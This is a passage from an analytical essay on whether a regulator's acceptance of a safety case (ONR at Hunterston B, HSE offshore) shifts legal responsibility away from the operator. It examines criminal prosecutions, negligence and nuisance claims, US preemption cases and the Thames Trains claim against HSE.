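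A few conditions do let ONR relieve the licensee of a particular obligation. Condition 34 requires the licensee to contain radioactive material and waste so far as is reasonably practicable, but it does not apply to waste discharged in accordance with an approved operating rule, so approval reduces the licensee's obligation. An agreement to extend an inspection interval has a similar effect, since a licensee that relies on it is not late. These exceptions are narrow, and neither affects the general duties in the 1974 Act.

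### Powers the licensee gives its regulator

The primary powers can be inflexible, and ONR considers them unnecessary for much of what it wants to control. It often relies instead on derived powers, which come from the licensee's own arrangements for complying with the licence conditions. For instance, a licensee might write into its modification procedure that it will not make any change in the highest safety category until ONR agrees.

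A hold point is a stage beyond which the licensee may not go until the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) releases it. For significant work, ONR usually does this with a formal letter called a licence instrument. Most licence instruments are agreements, but the licensee's arrangements may provide for other kinds. ONR might acknowledge a proposal, which implies that the licensee can proceed, or notify the licensee that it intends to assess the proposal first. It might also specify that a change needs its agreement even though the licensee's own classification would not have required it. For less significant work, an email or meeting minutes can be enough. ONR can also take a safety case "for information only" and let the licensee proceed.

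ONR says derived powers have "no statutory basis" and describes them as working-level administrative arrangements. If a licensee ignores one, ONR considers whether to use a primary power, such as a direction to halt the modification, or to take other enforcement action. But Condition 22 requires a licensee to implement its arrangements as well as make them, so a licensee that wrote a hold point into its procedure and then went past it has arguably broken the condition.

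The word "agreement" has two meanings here, and ONR gave both kinds at Hunterston B. It used the primary power in Condition 30 when it agreed to extend the operating period of Reactor 4 until 31 March 2021. It used a derived power, which is an administrative arrangement, when it agreed to the safety case for restarting Reactor 3 with a cracked core. Reactor 3 also needed a start-up consent after its routine maintenance, which ONR dealt with separately under a statutory power. The legal weight of a permission is therefore a poor guide to how much safety depends on it, since the most contentious question about Reactor 3 went through the administrative arrangement.

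It would be odd for a licensee to claim that a power it created had transferred responsibility to ONR. The licensee can also revise these powers after consulting ONR. But it is not entirely free in setting them, because ONR could use its primary powers instead if the arrangements gave it too little control.

### Restarting Hunterston B

Hunterston B had two gas-cooled reactors, run by a subsidiary of the French company EDF. Each core contained about 3,000 interlocking graphite bricks, each roughly 80 centimetres high. The graphite slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. Channels through it hold the fuel and the control rods that stop the reaction. Radiation makes the bricks shrink and eventually crack. If enough of them cracked, a channel might distort and a control rod might stick, most plausibly during an earthquake.

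ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), the report behind the decision on Reactor 3, gives the following account. In its previous safety case, EDF argued that the core could tolerate 700 cracked bricks, and set a lower working limit of 350. In March 2018 an inspection found that Reactor 3 had passed the lower limit, and the reactor stayed shut. EDF's predictions had not allowed for a crack in one brick causing cracks in its neighbours.

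EDF then wrote a new safety case and asked ONR to agree to it under the company's arrangements for Condition 22. EDF wanted to run the reactor for about six months, until the core's total output since it first started reached 16.425 terawatt-days. A year at 80 per cent power adds a little under half a terawatt-day. The new case raised the tolerable number of cracked bricks from 700 to 1,331. The core was no stronger, but EDF justified the increase by improvements in its methods for predicting how a damaged core would behave.

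Three specialist inspectors assessed the case.

- The *civil engineering* inspector judged EDF's model of how the concrete pressure vessel would move in an earthquake. This determined how hard the core would be shaken. The inspector was satisfied that the model was adequate.
- The *graphite* inspector judged how many bricks would crack and whether the control rods would still go in.
- The *fault studies* inspector judged whether the fuel would stay cool, whether it could still be moved safely and whether the control rods would work in other kinds of plant fault.

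New inspection results from Reactor 4 arrived in January 2020, too late for EDF's safety case, so the graphite inspector asked the company to redo its predictions with them. EDF's revised prediction was 781 cracked bricks after six months. Advisers independent of EDF made their own prediction for ONR, and it compared well with EDF's.

The earthquake itself was a harder problem. EDF had found that its earlier work left out a rocking motion of the building, and that the keys holding the bricks together could be up to 45 per cent weaker than it had assumed. With both corrections, and more cautious assumptions about the building, many more keys would be overloaded, so an earthquake might crack more bricks while the control rods were going in. After discussing this at length with the inspector, EDF produced a fuller argument than its first. It calculated that a 1-in-10,000-year earthquake could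 leave up to 100 more bricks with two or more cracks, on top of the 49 it already expected. The total of about 150 was half the 300 that its analysis showed the core could tolerate, and the inspector accepted that this left enough margin.

The fault studies inspector left the main question about control rods to the graphite inspector and recommended that the project inspector confirm the answer before ONR gave any agreement. The project inspector did so and recommended that ONR issue licence instrument 565. The report is dated 27 August 2020, and ONR (2020) announced the permission.

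ONR formally concluded that EDF had adequately justified the six months of operation. This is a judgement about the operator's argument, like HSE's offshore, but the inspectors did much more than read the document. They asked for new calculations, compared the predictions with independent ones and got EDF to strengthen a central part of the case. This scrutiny counts in favour of permissioning. EDF had also kept looking for problems and found both the rocking motion and the weaker keys itself. The report does not show how far EDF would have pursued the consequences if it had not needed ONR's agreement.

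The permission was also temporary, unlike offshore acceptance. To run beyond 16.425 terawatt-days, EDF needed more inspections and another safety case, and the graphite inspector thought EDF's method was close to the limit of what it could justify. In April 2021, ONR allowed a final period of operation, up to 16.7 terawatt-days for Reactor 3 and 16.52 for Reactor 4 (ONR, 2021). The station stopped generating in 2022.

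ONR can agree to a safety case while it still has questions about it. It let Hunterston B's Reactor 4 restart in 2019 although its assessment had identified matters for EDF to take forward, according to ONR's *Hunterston B Reactor 4* (2019). ONR thought none of them should prevent the restart, and said its inspectors would track them while the reactor ran.

### A finding on reasonable practicability

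HSE avoids saying that an offshore installation is safe, or that its operator has done everything reasonably practicable. ONR is sometimes less careful. In 2025 it assessed the safety case for Hunterston B after the fuel had been removed. ONR's *Hunterston B Power Station Post Defuelling Safety Case* (2025) reports that the project inspector found the case adequate and concluded, in almost the words of the general duty, that "risks have been reduced so far as reasonably practicable".

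The evidence behind this finding was proportionate to a quiet site. The fault analysis inspector sampled the relevant parts of the case. The electrical inspector found nothing significant to nuclear safety to assess, and the human factors and mechanical inspectors thought a detailed assessment would be disproportionate. ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) says that the evidence for any permission comes from a targeted sample, and that ONR decides whether the duty holder's assertion that it is safe to go ahead is adequate. A licensee that relied on the project inspector's finding would be relying on inspectors who had examined only part of what the licensee itself knew.

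ONR would not normally have given such a low-risk safety case much scrutiny, but it created a hold point because this was the first case of its type at one of EDF's gas-cooled stations and followed a new assessment standard. The internal hazards specialist found weaknesses in how the standard dealt with fires and with combinations of hazards. ONR raised these with EDF separately and still agreed to the case. The fault analysis inspector could vouch for the standard only where risks were low, because the case contained no serious faults to test it on.

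### When the regulator gets involved too early

Before that safety case reached ONR, EDF had put it through an independent internal assessment and its nuclear safety committee, which met on 19 March 2025. In its guidance, ONR tells licensees to submit a case only after their final internal committee has sanctioned it, and tells inspectors to check that the licensee has responded to the committee's advice.

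Inspectors do talk to licensees earlier than this, because they need to know what is coming and because early advice may stop a licensee from making a choice that rules out a safer design later. But ONR warns that engaging too early or too often can distract the licensee, harm its internal processes and compromise ONR's independence. It can also lead licensees to wrongly assume that ONR has accepted a draft. If a tight timetable forces inspectors to take a draft, they should give no formal feedback until the final version arrives.

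This guidance turns the Robens committee's worry about licensing into a working instruction. It is useful evidence because ONR has no obvious interest in admitting that its attention could weaken a licensee's own checks. It is not strong evidence, since it cites no incidents and ONR may simply be taking a sensible precaution. The effect is plausible, though, because an internal reviewer who knows that an inspector has seen the draft and raised no objection has a reason to spend less time on it.

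Generic design assessment, which is voluntary, goes further because ONR and the Environment Agency assess a new type of reactor before there is any licensee and without reference to a particular site. If the design is good enough, they can issue a design acceptance confirmation, which remains valid for ten years unless significant new information undermines it. ONR does not guarantee that a licence or a consent to build will follow, but it takes the results into account so that it need not reassess matters it has already judged adequate.

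A company that later builds the reactor therefore starts with a design that the regulator has largely examined already, and may be tempted to examine it less thoroughly itself. To counter this, ONR's *LC 26* (2025), a guide for inspectors, says the licensee must know enough about the design and safety case of all its plant to control the hazards, and must have a formally appointed authority in charge of the design. It is uncertain whether a new operator can catch up with a vendor and a regulator who have spent years on the same design.

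### Prime responsibility

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, states in the first of its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) that the prime responsibility for safety must rest with the person or organisation responsible for the activity that creates the radiation risk, and that a licensee cannot delegate it. In its separate requirements for governments, the IAEA says they should stipulate that complying with a regulator's requirements does not relieve the operator of this responsibility. The regulator also has responsibilities of its own, and the second principle calls for a legal framework that includes an independent regulator.

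British law follows the same principle. The licensee has an absolute responsibility for complying with its licence conditions, and ONR says it cannot legally pass its duties or liabilities on to others. If a contractor breaks a condition, the contractor and the licensee are both guilty. A parent company may set strategy, but it may not stop the licensee from shutting down a reactor. In these examples, any responsibility other parties have adds to the licensee's and does not replace it. However, the examples mostly concern contractors, tenants and owners, who cannot forbid the licensee to operate. The regulator can, so a licensee that might rely on its regulator is in a different position.

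A licensee also cannot end its responsibility by giving up its licence. Its period of responsibility continues until another licensee takes over, the Crown occupies the site and no licence is needed, or ONR states in writing that there is no longer any danger from radiation there. ONR takes "no danger" to mean an added risk of death below one in a million a year for the person most exposed. When ONR gives this notice, its judgement ends the operator's responsibility for the site but does not pass it to ONR.

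The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, reported in November 2025 that the system was too complex, too risk-averse and too concerned with process. The government accepted its recommendations in principle. The Taskforce was concerned mainly with cost and delay, and did not set out to show that regulators had taken over licensees' legal duties. But excessive caution can affect who makes a decision in practice. If a licensee adds a safety system mainly because it expects an inspector to ask for one, the inspector's preferences have shaped a choice that the licensee was supposed to make. The licensee remains fully liable and the plant may be safer, but its engineers have practised working out what ONR will agree to, which is not always the same as working out what could go wrong.

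## Whether acceptance protects the operator in court

The obvious argument for an operator on trial after an explosion is that the regulator's specialists read its safety case, asked questions and let it start operating. No leading British judgment seems to have ruled on this argument where the accepted safety case was itself flawed. A lawyer would have to work out the answer from the general law on proof, official advice and permits.

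### The burden of proof

Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a defendant accused of failing to do something "so far as is reasonably practicable" must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The defendant only has to show that this is more likely than not, and the prosecution still has to prove that the defendant owed the duty and exposed people to a risk. In most criminal trials a reasonable doubt is enough for an acquittal, but here a jury that cannot decide whether a blast wall was reasonably practicable must convict the company that left it out.

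In 1975 an MP asked the government to move the burden of proof under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused on the grounds that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their statutory duty (Hansard, 1975). An offshore operator has also had to write its reasoning down, so it ought to have better evidence than most employers. The Court of Appeal later upheld section 40 in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), rejecting the argument that it infringed the presumption of innocence. According to a note by the law firm CMS, *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, the decision appears to have settled a conflict between lower courts.

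Acceptance is unlikely to help an operator argue that there was no risk. In March 2018 Exolum, which runs Britain's main fuel pipeline network, sent contractors to dig down to a temporary clamp that it thought might be leaking. The pipe held petrol at about 55 bar. Exolum's own policy was to lower the pressure and switch to a less volatile fuel if it suspected a leak, but it did neither before the digging started. The leak turned out to be a fast drip, and the company later argued that the danger had been only hypothetical. A jury convicted it under sections 2 and 3. Lady Justice Andrews (2024), in *Exolum Pipeline System LTD v Health And Safety Executive*, refused leave to appeal against the conviction, although the court cut the fine from £2.3 million to £1.5 million. She held that the existence of a foreseeable risk is an objective fact, so it was irrelevant that senior managers had not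 expected a significant leak. The case did not concern a regulator's acceptance, but it is hard to see why an inspector's belief about the risk would count when the managers' belief did not.

Acceptance helps the operator more on the question of what was reasonably practicable. HSE's assessors are supposed to look for further practicable measures, so the operator can argue that a competent specialist looked and asked for nothing more. A jury may treat that as evidence. Its weight depends on whether the specialist considered the particular measure and had the right facts when doing so. If the operator had supplied a leak rate that was far too low, the assessor's opinion would show only that the assessor had believed the wrong figure.

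Under section 17 of the 1974 Act, if the accused in a criminal trial did not follow a relevant code of practice approved by HSE, the court must treat the breach as proved on that point unless the accused shows that it complied with the law in some other way. Parliament made no corresponding rule in favour of a company with an accepted safety case.

The defences in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* do not include the authority's acceptance of a safety case, so an operator cannot plead that acceptance in court. Offences under the Regulations carry a maximum of two years' imprisonment, and section 40 applies to them.

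The Regulations provide for lifting a duty through exemption, which is a separate decision from acceptance. Under regulation 35, the authority may exempt an operator from a requirement of the Regulations by a written certificate if it is satisfied that nobody's health and safety will suffer. The power covers only requirements in the Regulations, so an operator with a certificate would still owe the general duties.

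### Relying on what an official said

English criminal law offers little protection to a defendant whom the authorities misled. In *Surrey County Council v Battersby* (1965), a woman who looked after other people's children asked the council whether she needed to notify it, and an officer told her she did not. The council then prosecuted her. The High Court held that the officer's wrong advice was no defence.

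A court can still stop a prosecution as an abuse of process. In *Postermobile v Brent London Borough Council* (1997), planning officers had told an advertising company that it did not need consent for some temporary hoardings, and the High Court would not let the same council prosecute the company for putting them up. The Court of Appeal set out a stricter test in *R v Abu Hamza* (2006). A prosecution is unlikely to be an abuse unless those in charge of the investigation or prosecution unequivocally assured the defendant that he would not be prosecuted, and he acted on that assurance to his detriment. Even then, the prosecution may go ahead if new facts emerge.

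An operator with an accepted safety case would struggle at each stage of that test. HSE promises nothing about prosecution when it accepts a safety case, and an accident tends to reveal facts that the assessor did not have. Many North Sea cases also go to court in Scotland, where HSE investigates but the procurator fiscal decides whether to prosecute. Scots law has a similar plea, called oppression, but the operator would have to explain why HSE's decision should bind a different public body.

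Canadian law is more generous, because the Supreme Court recognises "officially induced error" as an excuse for someone who reasonably relied on wrong legal advice from a suitable official. There is a good argument for this, since it looks unfair for the state to tell people that something is lawful and then punish them for doing it. But the excuse covers mistakes about the law. It doesn't cover an operator that knew what the law required but got the engineering wrong, such as one that misjudged its leak rate or put a cable in the wrong place.

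Acceptance could still help the operator argue for a lighter sentence. In *R v Arrowsmith* (1974), a pacifist handed leaflets to soldiers after an earlier letter from the Director of Public Prosecutions led her to believe he would not prosecute. The Court of Appeal rejected this as a defence but took it into account in reducing her sentence. For health and safety offences, the English sentencing guideline ranks culpability from low to very high. A company that made significant efforts to deal with the risk belongs near the bottom, and an operator could offer its work on the safety case, and HSE's acceptance of it, as evidence of such efforts. But the safety case could also count against the operator, because it records in detail the systems the operator was supposed to follow. The trial judge in Exolum's case began by placing the company in the middle of the range because it had systems but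 had not followed them adequately.

### Operators that courts have convicted

Shell's Brent Bravo platform had been running since the 1970s, and by 2003 no such platform could lawfully operate without an accepted safety case, so it almost certainly had one. In November 2002 a technician found a one-millimetre hole in a drain line inside one of the platform's concrete legs. Shell classed the line as safety-critical, but the repair was a piece of neoprene held on by two jubilee clips. It did not meet Shell's standards, and the company's onshore technical authority had not approved it.

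Ten months later, the patch was still there and leaking badly. Sean McCue and Keith Moncrieff went down to replace it on 11 September 2003 and died after inhaling hydrocarbon vapour. An emergency shutdown valve that had failed its test the previous month stayed open and made the release much worse. In *Fatal Accident Inquiry into Deaths*, Sheriff Harris found that Shell had restarted the platform in August, knowing about the faulty valve, without a robust assessment of the possible consequences.

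Shell admitted three breaches of health and safety law and was fined £900,000, thought at the time to be the largest fine on a company after a North Sea accident. According to BBC News' *Shell fined £900,000 over deaths* (2005), the sheriff spoke of a "substantial catalogue of errors" and gave credit for early guilty pleas. The BBC did not report that Shell received any credit for its accepted safety case, or that anyone argued it should. Shell's production director said outside the court that the company felt "100% responsible".

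The offshore union OILC said it accused Shell in March 2003 of breaching regulations, and complained that HSE replied in August that staff were not at risk. HSE's inspector responded by listing 15 enforcement notices against Shell in the previous year. If the union's account is right, Shell had a recent and fairly specific official opinion in its favour as well as an accepted safety case, and still pleaded guilty.

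Other operators have also been prosecuted and fined. Shell pleaded guilty to two charges under the offshore fire and explosion regulations and was fined £560,000 after more than 1,750 kilograms of hydrocarbons escaped on Brent Charlie in 2017. According to HSE's *Shell UK fined £560,000 following major hydrocarbon release*, the sheriff said Shell should have recognised that a temporary pipe section was unsuitable and replaced it. Ensco Offshore UK, a drilling rig company, pleaded guilty under section 3 after a worker died during a rig move, and the court in Aberdeen fined it on 18 May 2026, according to HSE (2026). In the nuclear industry, the company running the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield pleaded guilty in 2006 to breaching three licence conditions and was fined £500,000, after dissolved fuel had leaked unnoticed for months.

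These convictions are limited evidence on whether acceptance protects an operator, because the companies pleaded guilty and no judge had to rule on its legal effect. The known failures were also mostly in how people ran the plant, which acceptance does not cover. For example, a safety case is unlikely to have described the use of neoprene and jubilee clips.

Transco is a better test because it fought the charge. In December 1999 a corroded gas main leaked at Larkhall, near Glasgow, and the explosion killed a family of four in their home. Transco also needed a safety case, because regulations made in 1996 bar a company from conveying gas through a network until HSE has accepted one. A jury convicted it under section 3 in August 2005 and the judge fined it £15 million. HSE notes in *Court case against Transco* that in September 2000 it ordered the company to replace old mains faster, which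 led to the removal of some 2,500 kilometres of similar pipe. HSE had presumably tolerated the slower programme until then, but Transco was still convicted. The conviction does not show how much the jury blamed the pace of replacement and how much other failings.

### Claims for compensation

An injured worker cannot sue for breach of the general duties, so the families would usually sue in negligence, arguing that the operator did not take reasonable care. An operator cannot meet its duty of care by leaving safety to someone competent. In *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1937), a mine owner argued that it had met its duty by appointing a qualified manager, as mining law required. The House of Lords held that the owner was still liable for an unsafe system of work. Appointing that manager did not relieve the owner of its duty, so an outside inspector's acceptance of a safety case is unlikely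 to relieve an operator.

Official guidance can nevertheless affect what counts as reasonable. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a woman whose hearing had been damaged by noise in a knitting factory sued her former employer. A 1972 government code had set the limit at 90 decibels, and she had worked at levels somewhat below it. The Supreme Court held, by three to two, that an ordinary employer had been entitled to rely on the code until the late 1980s. But two larger companies in the same litigation were liable from an earlier date because they knew more about the danger than the average employer.

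That distinction matters offshore because an operator nearly always knows its own platform better than HSE does, which makes it more like the two better-informed companies than the ordinary factory owner. A published code also sets a standard for a whole industry, whereas acceptance is an opinion about one company's argument, based on facts the company chose to send.

*Barr v Biffa Waste Services* (2012) concerned a landfill site near Ware in Hertfordshire, where Biffa had an environmental permit to tip pre-treated household waste. The waste stank, and residents of 152 households sued in nuisance, the branch of law that protects people's use and enjoyment of their homes. The trial judge rejected their claims. He thought the old law of nuisance had to fit with modern regulation, so a company that complied with its detailed permit and took proper care was using its land reasonably. He also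 proposed a threshold that would require neighbours to tolerate about one smelly day a week.

The Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge on both points. Lord Justice Carnwath held that the residents did not have to prove negligence or a breach of the permit. The regulator had controlled how Biffa tipped its waste, but it had not authorised Biffa to make its neighbours' homes smell, and a regulatory scheme does not reduce people's private rights unless Parliament provides for that, expressly or by necessary implication. The trial judge's view had some merit, since it is hard on a company to obey every official instruction and still lose. But under his approach the residents would have lost their claim because of an arrangement between Biffa and its regulator in which they had no part.

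Parliament sometimes authorises a nuisance. In *Allen v Gulf Oil Refining* (1981), the House of Lords held that a private Act for building a refinery at Milford Haven also protected the company from claims over any nuisance that inevitably resulted from running a refinery there. That protection came from the Act, not from an official's opinion of the refinery. The 2015 Regulations contain nothing comparable, and a fatal explosion that rerouting a cable would have prevented is not an inevitable result of producing oil.

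### Liability without fault on nuclear sites

An operator's liability after a nuclear accident hardly depends on whether it was careful. Under section 7 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, the licensee has a duty to secure that no occurrence involving nuclear matter on its site injures anyone, damages anyone else's property or significantly impairs the environment. This duty is not qualified by "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a claimant has to prove only the harm and its cause.

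Section 12 of the Act also provides that, with narrow exceptions, nobody except the licensee is liable for the same harm. A neighbour cannot sue the company that designed the reactor or the firm that made a faulty valve. Lawyers call this channelling, and it comes from the Paris Convention of 1960. It gives victims a defendant they can identify, lets suppliers do business without fear of ruin, and means the limited supply of nuclear insurance covers one company for each site. In return, the licensee's liability is capped, and the cap for a large site is rising in annual steps to €1.2 billion. The licensee must also hold insurance or other approved cover.

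Suppose that ONR and EDF had been wrong about the cracked graphite at Hunterston B, and radioactive material had reached a nearby farm. The farmer would have sued EDF's subsidiary and won. Neither ONR's agreement to the restart nor EDF's long effort to improve its analysis would have reduced the claim. Channelling moves liability towards the operator and away from everyone else. It applies only to harm in which the radioactive properties of the material played a part, so a worker scalded by ordinary steam would have to claim under the general law.

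### When approval does block a claim

In the United States, an official approval can protect the company that obtained it. In 1996, a doctor opening Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a balloon catheter beyond its rated pressure. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, arguing that it was liable under New York law for a defective design and inadequate labelling. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review for medical devices.

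The Supreme Court ruled for Medtronic, eight to one, in *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008). It relied on a clause Congress added to the device law in 1976, which bars states from imposing any requirement on a device's safety or effectiveness that differs from, or adds to, the federal ones. The Court found that the FDA had imposed federal requirements on Medtronic's catheter, because it had weighed the catheter's risks against its benefits and would not let Medtronic change the design, manufacture or labelling in any way that affected safety without further permission. The majority also considered a jury's verdict a state requirement, because finding a design defective amounts to requiring the manufacturer to sell a different one. Justice Scalia added that a jury sees the patient the device hurt but not the patients it helped.

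Justice Ginsburg dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop states from running their own approval systems, and found it hard to believe that a law passed to protect patients had taken away their only means of getting compensation. Her objection has force because the decision protected Medtronic without making the FDA pay, so the cost stayed with the patient. A patient may still sue, but only if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements, for instance by departing from the approved design.

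The same clause did not protect the same company twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996). A woman's pacemaker had failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had allowed the pacemaker onto the market because it was substantially equivalent to older devices. That review mainly tested similarity and took about 20 hours on average, against 1,200 for premarket approval. The Court allowed her claims to proceed because the FDA had never decided that the design was safe, so there was no federal requirement about the design for a jury to contradict.

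Thorough review is not enough to protect a company, as *Wyeth v Levine* (2009) shows. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug whose label the FDA had approved. She argued that the warning was too weak, and the Court upheld her award. Congress had enacted no clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. In *PLIVA v Mensing* (2011), the Court did block claims against makers of generic drugs, who have to copy the original label and could not have changed it alone.

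FDA approval therefore protected Medtronic but not Wyeth, because the courts looked beyond the word "approval" to the statute, what the official had decided, and whether the company was free to do better. Offshore acceptance shares some features that mattered to the Court in *Riegel*: specialists examine an individual installation, the operator has to follow the arrangements it described, and material changes need a fresh decision. But the operator may improve on its safety case, and sometimes must. Most importantly, Parliament has not enacted a provision making acceptance conclusive.

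### The misplaced cable in court

The operators of the two imaginary platforms, where the same misplaced cable disabled the fire pumps, face the same charges under sections 2 and 3. A prosecutor can easily prove the risk. Each operator then has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, which neither can do because rerouting the cable was cheap. Platform A's operator may point out that HSE accepted the case, but the prosecutor will ask whether HSE ever saw the cable drawing, which the operator had in its own files.

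Acceptance might even leave Platform A's operator worse off. It had to follow the arrangements in its accepted case, which described the pumps as protected, and a prosecutor could arguably add a charge for failing to do so. Platform B's operator would not face that charge. Acceptance is most likely to help at sentencing, but only a little, because Platform B's operator did the same work and sent it to a competent regulator too.

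The families on both platforms would probably win in negligence, and for the same reason. A clause like the American one could lead to different outcomes, since it would give Platform A's operator an argument that Platform B's operator did not have. Even then, the argument might fail because the regulator had accepted a platform with protected pumps and the operator was running one without them.

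## Whether the regulator can be held liable

Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a company that has compensated the victims of an accident can seek a contribution from anyone else liable for the same harm, and the court decides what share is fair. After compensating the bereaved families, the operator of Platform A could therefore try to recover some of the money from HSE, whose assessors accepted the safety case. It would first have to show that the families could have sued HSE successfully.

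On a nuclear site, a claim against the regulator would fail if radiation caused the damage, because channelling makes the licensee alone liable. Offshore, the families would have to prove that HSE owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness helped cause the deaths. The duty is the hardest to establish. No British court seems to have decided whether a regulator owes workers a duty of care when it accepts a safety case. The closest case is a claim by a train company.

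### The Ladbroke Grove claim

On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, about two miles outside Paddington station in London, and collided almost head-on with a Great Western express. The crash killed 31 people and injured hundreds. Railtrack, a separate company, controlled the track and the signals, and HSE's Railway Inspectorate supervised safety.

Railtrack had remodelled the lines outside Paddington and introduced new signalling in two phases, which it completed around January 1995 and October 1996. According to CMS's *Contribution Claim against the Health & Safety Executive (HSE)*, Railtrack asked HSE to approve the signalling and HSE never did, yet trains ran through it for three years. Thames Trains complained that HSE had let the trains run without approval, not that it had given approval too easily.

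By July 2002 Thames Trains had paid £12 million to survivors and bereaved families, according to BBC News' *HSE faces Paddington claim* (2002), and many of the 500 or more claims were still open. Its insurer told Insurance Times that the case against HSE was about "the whole safety environment", including the infrastructure and the driver training regime. Thames Trains argued that HSE had duties under statute and at common law, and that it had taken on a particular duty to passengers and railway workers by involving itself so closely in the junction. The company also sued Railtrack.

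HSE asked the High Court to strike out the claim. On such an application, the judge assumes that the claimant can prove its facts and decides only whether the claim could succeed in law. HSE argued that it had a "blanket immunity" from personal injury claims over how it carried out its statutory functions. Parliament has given the Financial Conduct Authority something close to blanket immunity, so that it generally owes no damages for its regulatory work unless it acts in bad faith, but it has not done the same for HSE.

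Mr Justice Morland refused to strike out the claim in July 2002. He accepted that HSE did not owe a duty to every passenger and railway worker merely because it was the safety regulator, but he thought a court might find a duty on the particular facts. CMS reports that the fact he found most persuasive was HSE's alleged detailed knowledge of the dangerous signalling over three years. He described HSE as a "longstop" whose specific purpose was to protect people from injury, unlike regulators that guard against financial loss. He also distinguished decisions about spending public money, which courts are reluctant to second-guess, from carelessness in routine inspection and supervision.

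BBC News reported the judge as saying that the crash was probably due to the Thames driver's failure to keep a lookout and to a failure by Railtrack, and that HSE had "neither the staff, nor the resources nor the funding" to do the companies' safety work. So even if Thames Trains had won at trial, HSE's share of the bill might have been small.

The Court of Appeal let the claim continue in May 2003. According to XpertHR's *Health and Safety Executive v Thames Trains Ltd*, the court ruled that HSE may in some circumstances owe a duty of care to accident victims. Insurance Times reports that HSE then failed to get leave to appeal to the House of Lords. These rulings established only that the claim was arguable, and no court went on to decide whether HSE had owed a duty or breached one.

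The case ended without a trial. The Health and Safety Commission (2005) recorded in HSE's accounts for the year to March 2005 that Thames Trains had discontinued its action and that HSE was reclaiming its costs. A claimant who drops a case normally has to pay the other side's costs, so Thames Trains apparently got nothing from HSE and owed it money.

The accounts give no reason, but the law had become less favourable to the company in the meantime. On 1 April 2004 the House of Lords decided *Gorringe v Calderdale*, in which a woman who had driven into a bus just over the crest of a hill argued that the council should have painted "SLOW" on the road. The Lords held that a public body's failure to use a statutory power does not in itself give an injured person a right to damages. This undermined the argument that HSE was liable for not using its powers at Ladbroke Grove, but did not rule out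 the argument based on HSE's close involvement.

Four days later an Old Bailey judge fined Thames Trains a record £2 million for failing to ensure that the driver was properly trained, BBC News' *Paddington crash firm fined £2m* (2004) reported. The company had admitted two breaches of health and safety law. HSE had brought the prosecution while Thames Trains was suing it, and the company's complaints about HSE did not prevent the fine.

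### Ships, aircraft and a bungee jump

Courts had already heard several claims over faulty safety inspections. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a cargo ship developed a crack in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from the ship's classification society, a body that sets technical standards for ships and checks them, first called for permanent repairs. The shipowners objected to the expense, and he let the ship sail with temporary repairs. It sank within days. The cargo was worth about $6 million, but the shipowners could limit their liability to about $500,000, so the cargo's owners sued the society for the rest.

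The House of Lords rejected the claim by four to one. Lord Steyn thought that a duty of care would upset the division of risk between shipowners and cargo owners under international rules and add another layer of insurance. He also feared that classification societies would become defensive and neglect their work on safety at sea. The cargo owners had not relied on the surveyor, and may not even have known about him. Lord Lloyd dissented, and his view has some appeal, since the surveyor had gone aboard, seen the crack and said the ship could sail.

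In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that the Popular Flying Association and its inspector owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in a light aircraft that the inspector had certified as fit to fly. An amateur had built the aircraft from a kit, and it crashed on a test flight, allegedly because the gearbox did not suit the propeller. It could not lawfully fly without the certificate, and passengers have to trust that somebody competent has checked the aircraft. The court treated *Marc Rich* as a case about lost property that did not settle what an inspector owes to people who are injured.

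The bungee jumping case is the only one of the three that involved HSE. Mr Harris ran jumps from a mobile crane, and an HSE inspector's advice led councils to restrict his business. He claimed that the advice was careless and had cost him money. In *Harris v Evans and Health and Safety Executive* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed him no duty of care, even if the requirements were negligently excessive. The judges feared that such a duty would make inspectors too cautious about protecting the public, and Harris could use the statutory appeal against official notices. Summaries of the case add that the inspector's duty was to the public, but this describes his statutory job and does not mean that a member of the public could sue him for doing it badly.

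The House of Lords took a similar view in *Trent Strategic Health Authority v Jain* (2009), where an authority had effectively destroyed a nursing home business by getting its registration cancelled without warning the owners. The owners won their appeal too late to save the business, and still had no claim in negligence. An operator whose platform burns down would therefore have little hope of recovering its loss from HSE. Its best chance of recovering anything from HSE is through the claims arising from the deaths.

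Courts in these decisions repeatedly consider whether the victim relied on the inspector, how much control the inspector had over the danger, and whether the victim suffered physical injury or only financial loss. The House of Lords gave heavy weight to control in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006). British geologists had tested wells in Bangladesh without looking for arsenic, and a villager who drank contaminated water sued their parent body. Lord Hoffmann distinguished *Perrett* because the geologists had no control over or responsibility for the water supply.

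On this reasoning the families from Platform A have a respectable case. Their relatives died, HSE could have kept the platform shut, and Barrell had said that acceptance would give isolated workers an extra level of assurance. But the inspector in *Perrett* examined the aircraft itself, whereas HSE judges a document without verifying the facts in it. An offshore worker who relied on HSE to have looked at the cables would have been relying on a check that HSE never claimed to make.

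### Making matters worse or failing to protect

The Supreme Court has since put more weight on whether a person carelessly made matters worse, which usually makes them liable, or failed to protect somebody from a danger that already existed, which usually does not. The same rule applies to public bodies.

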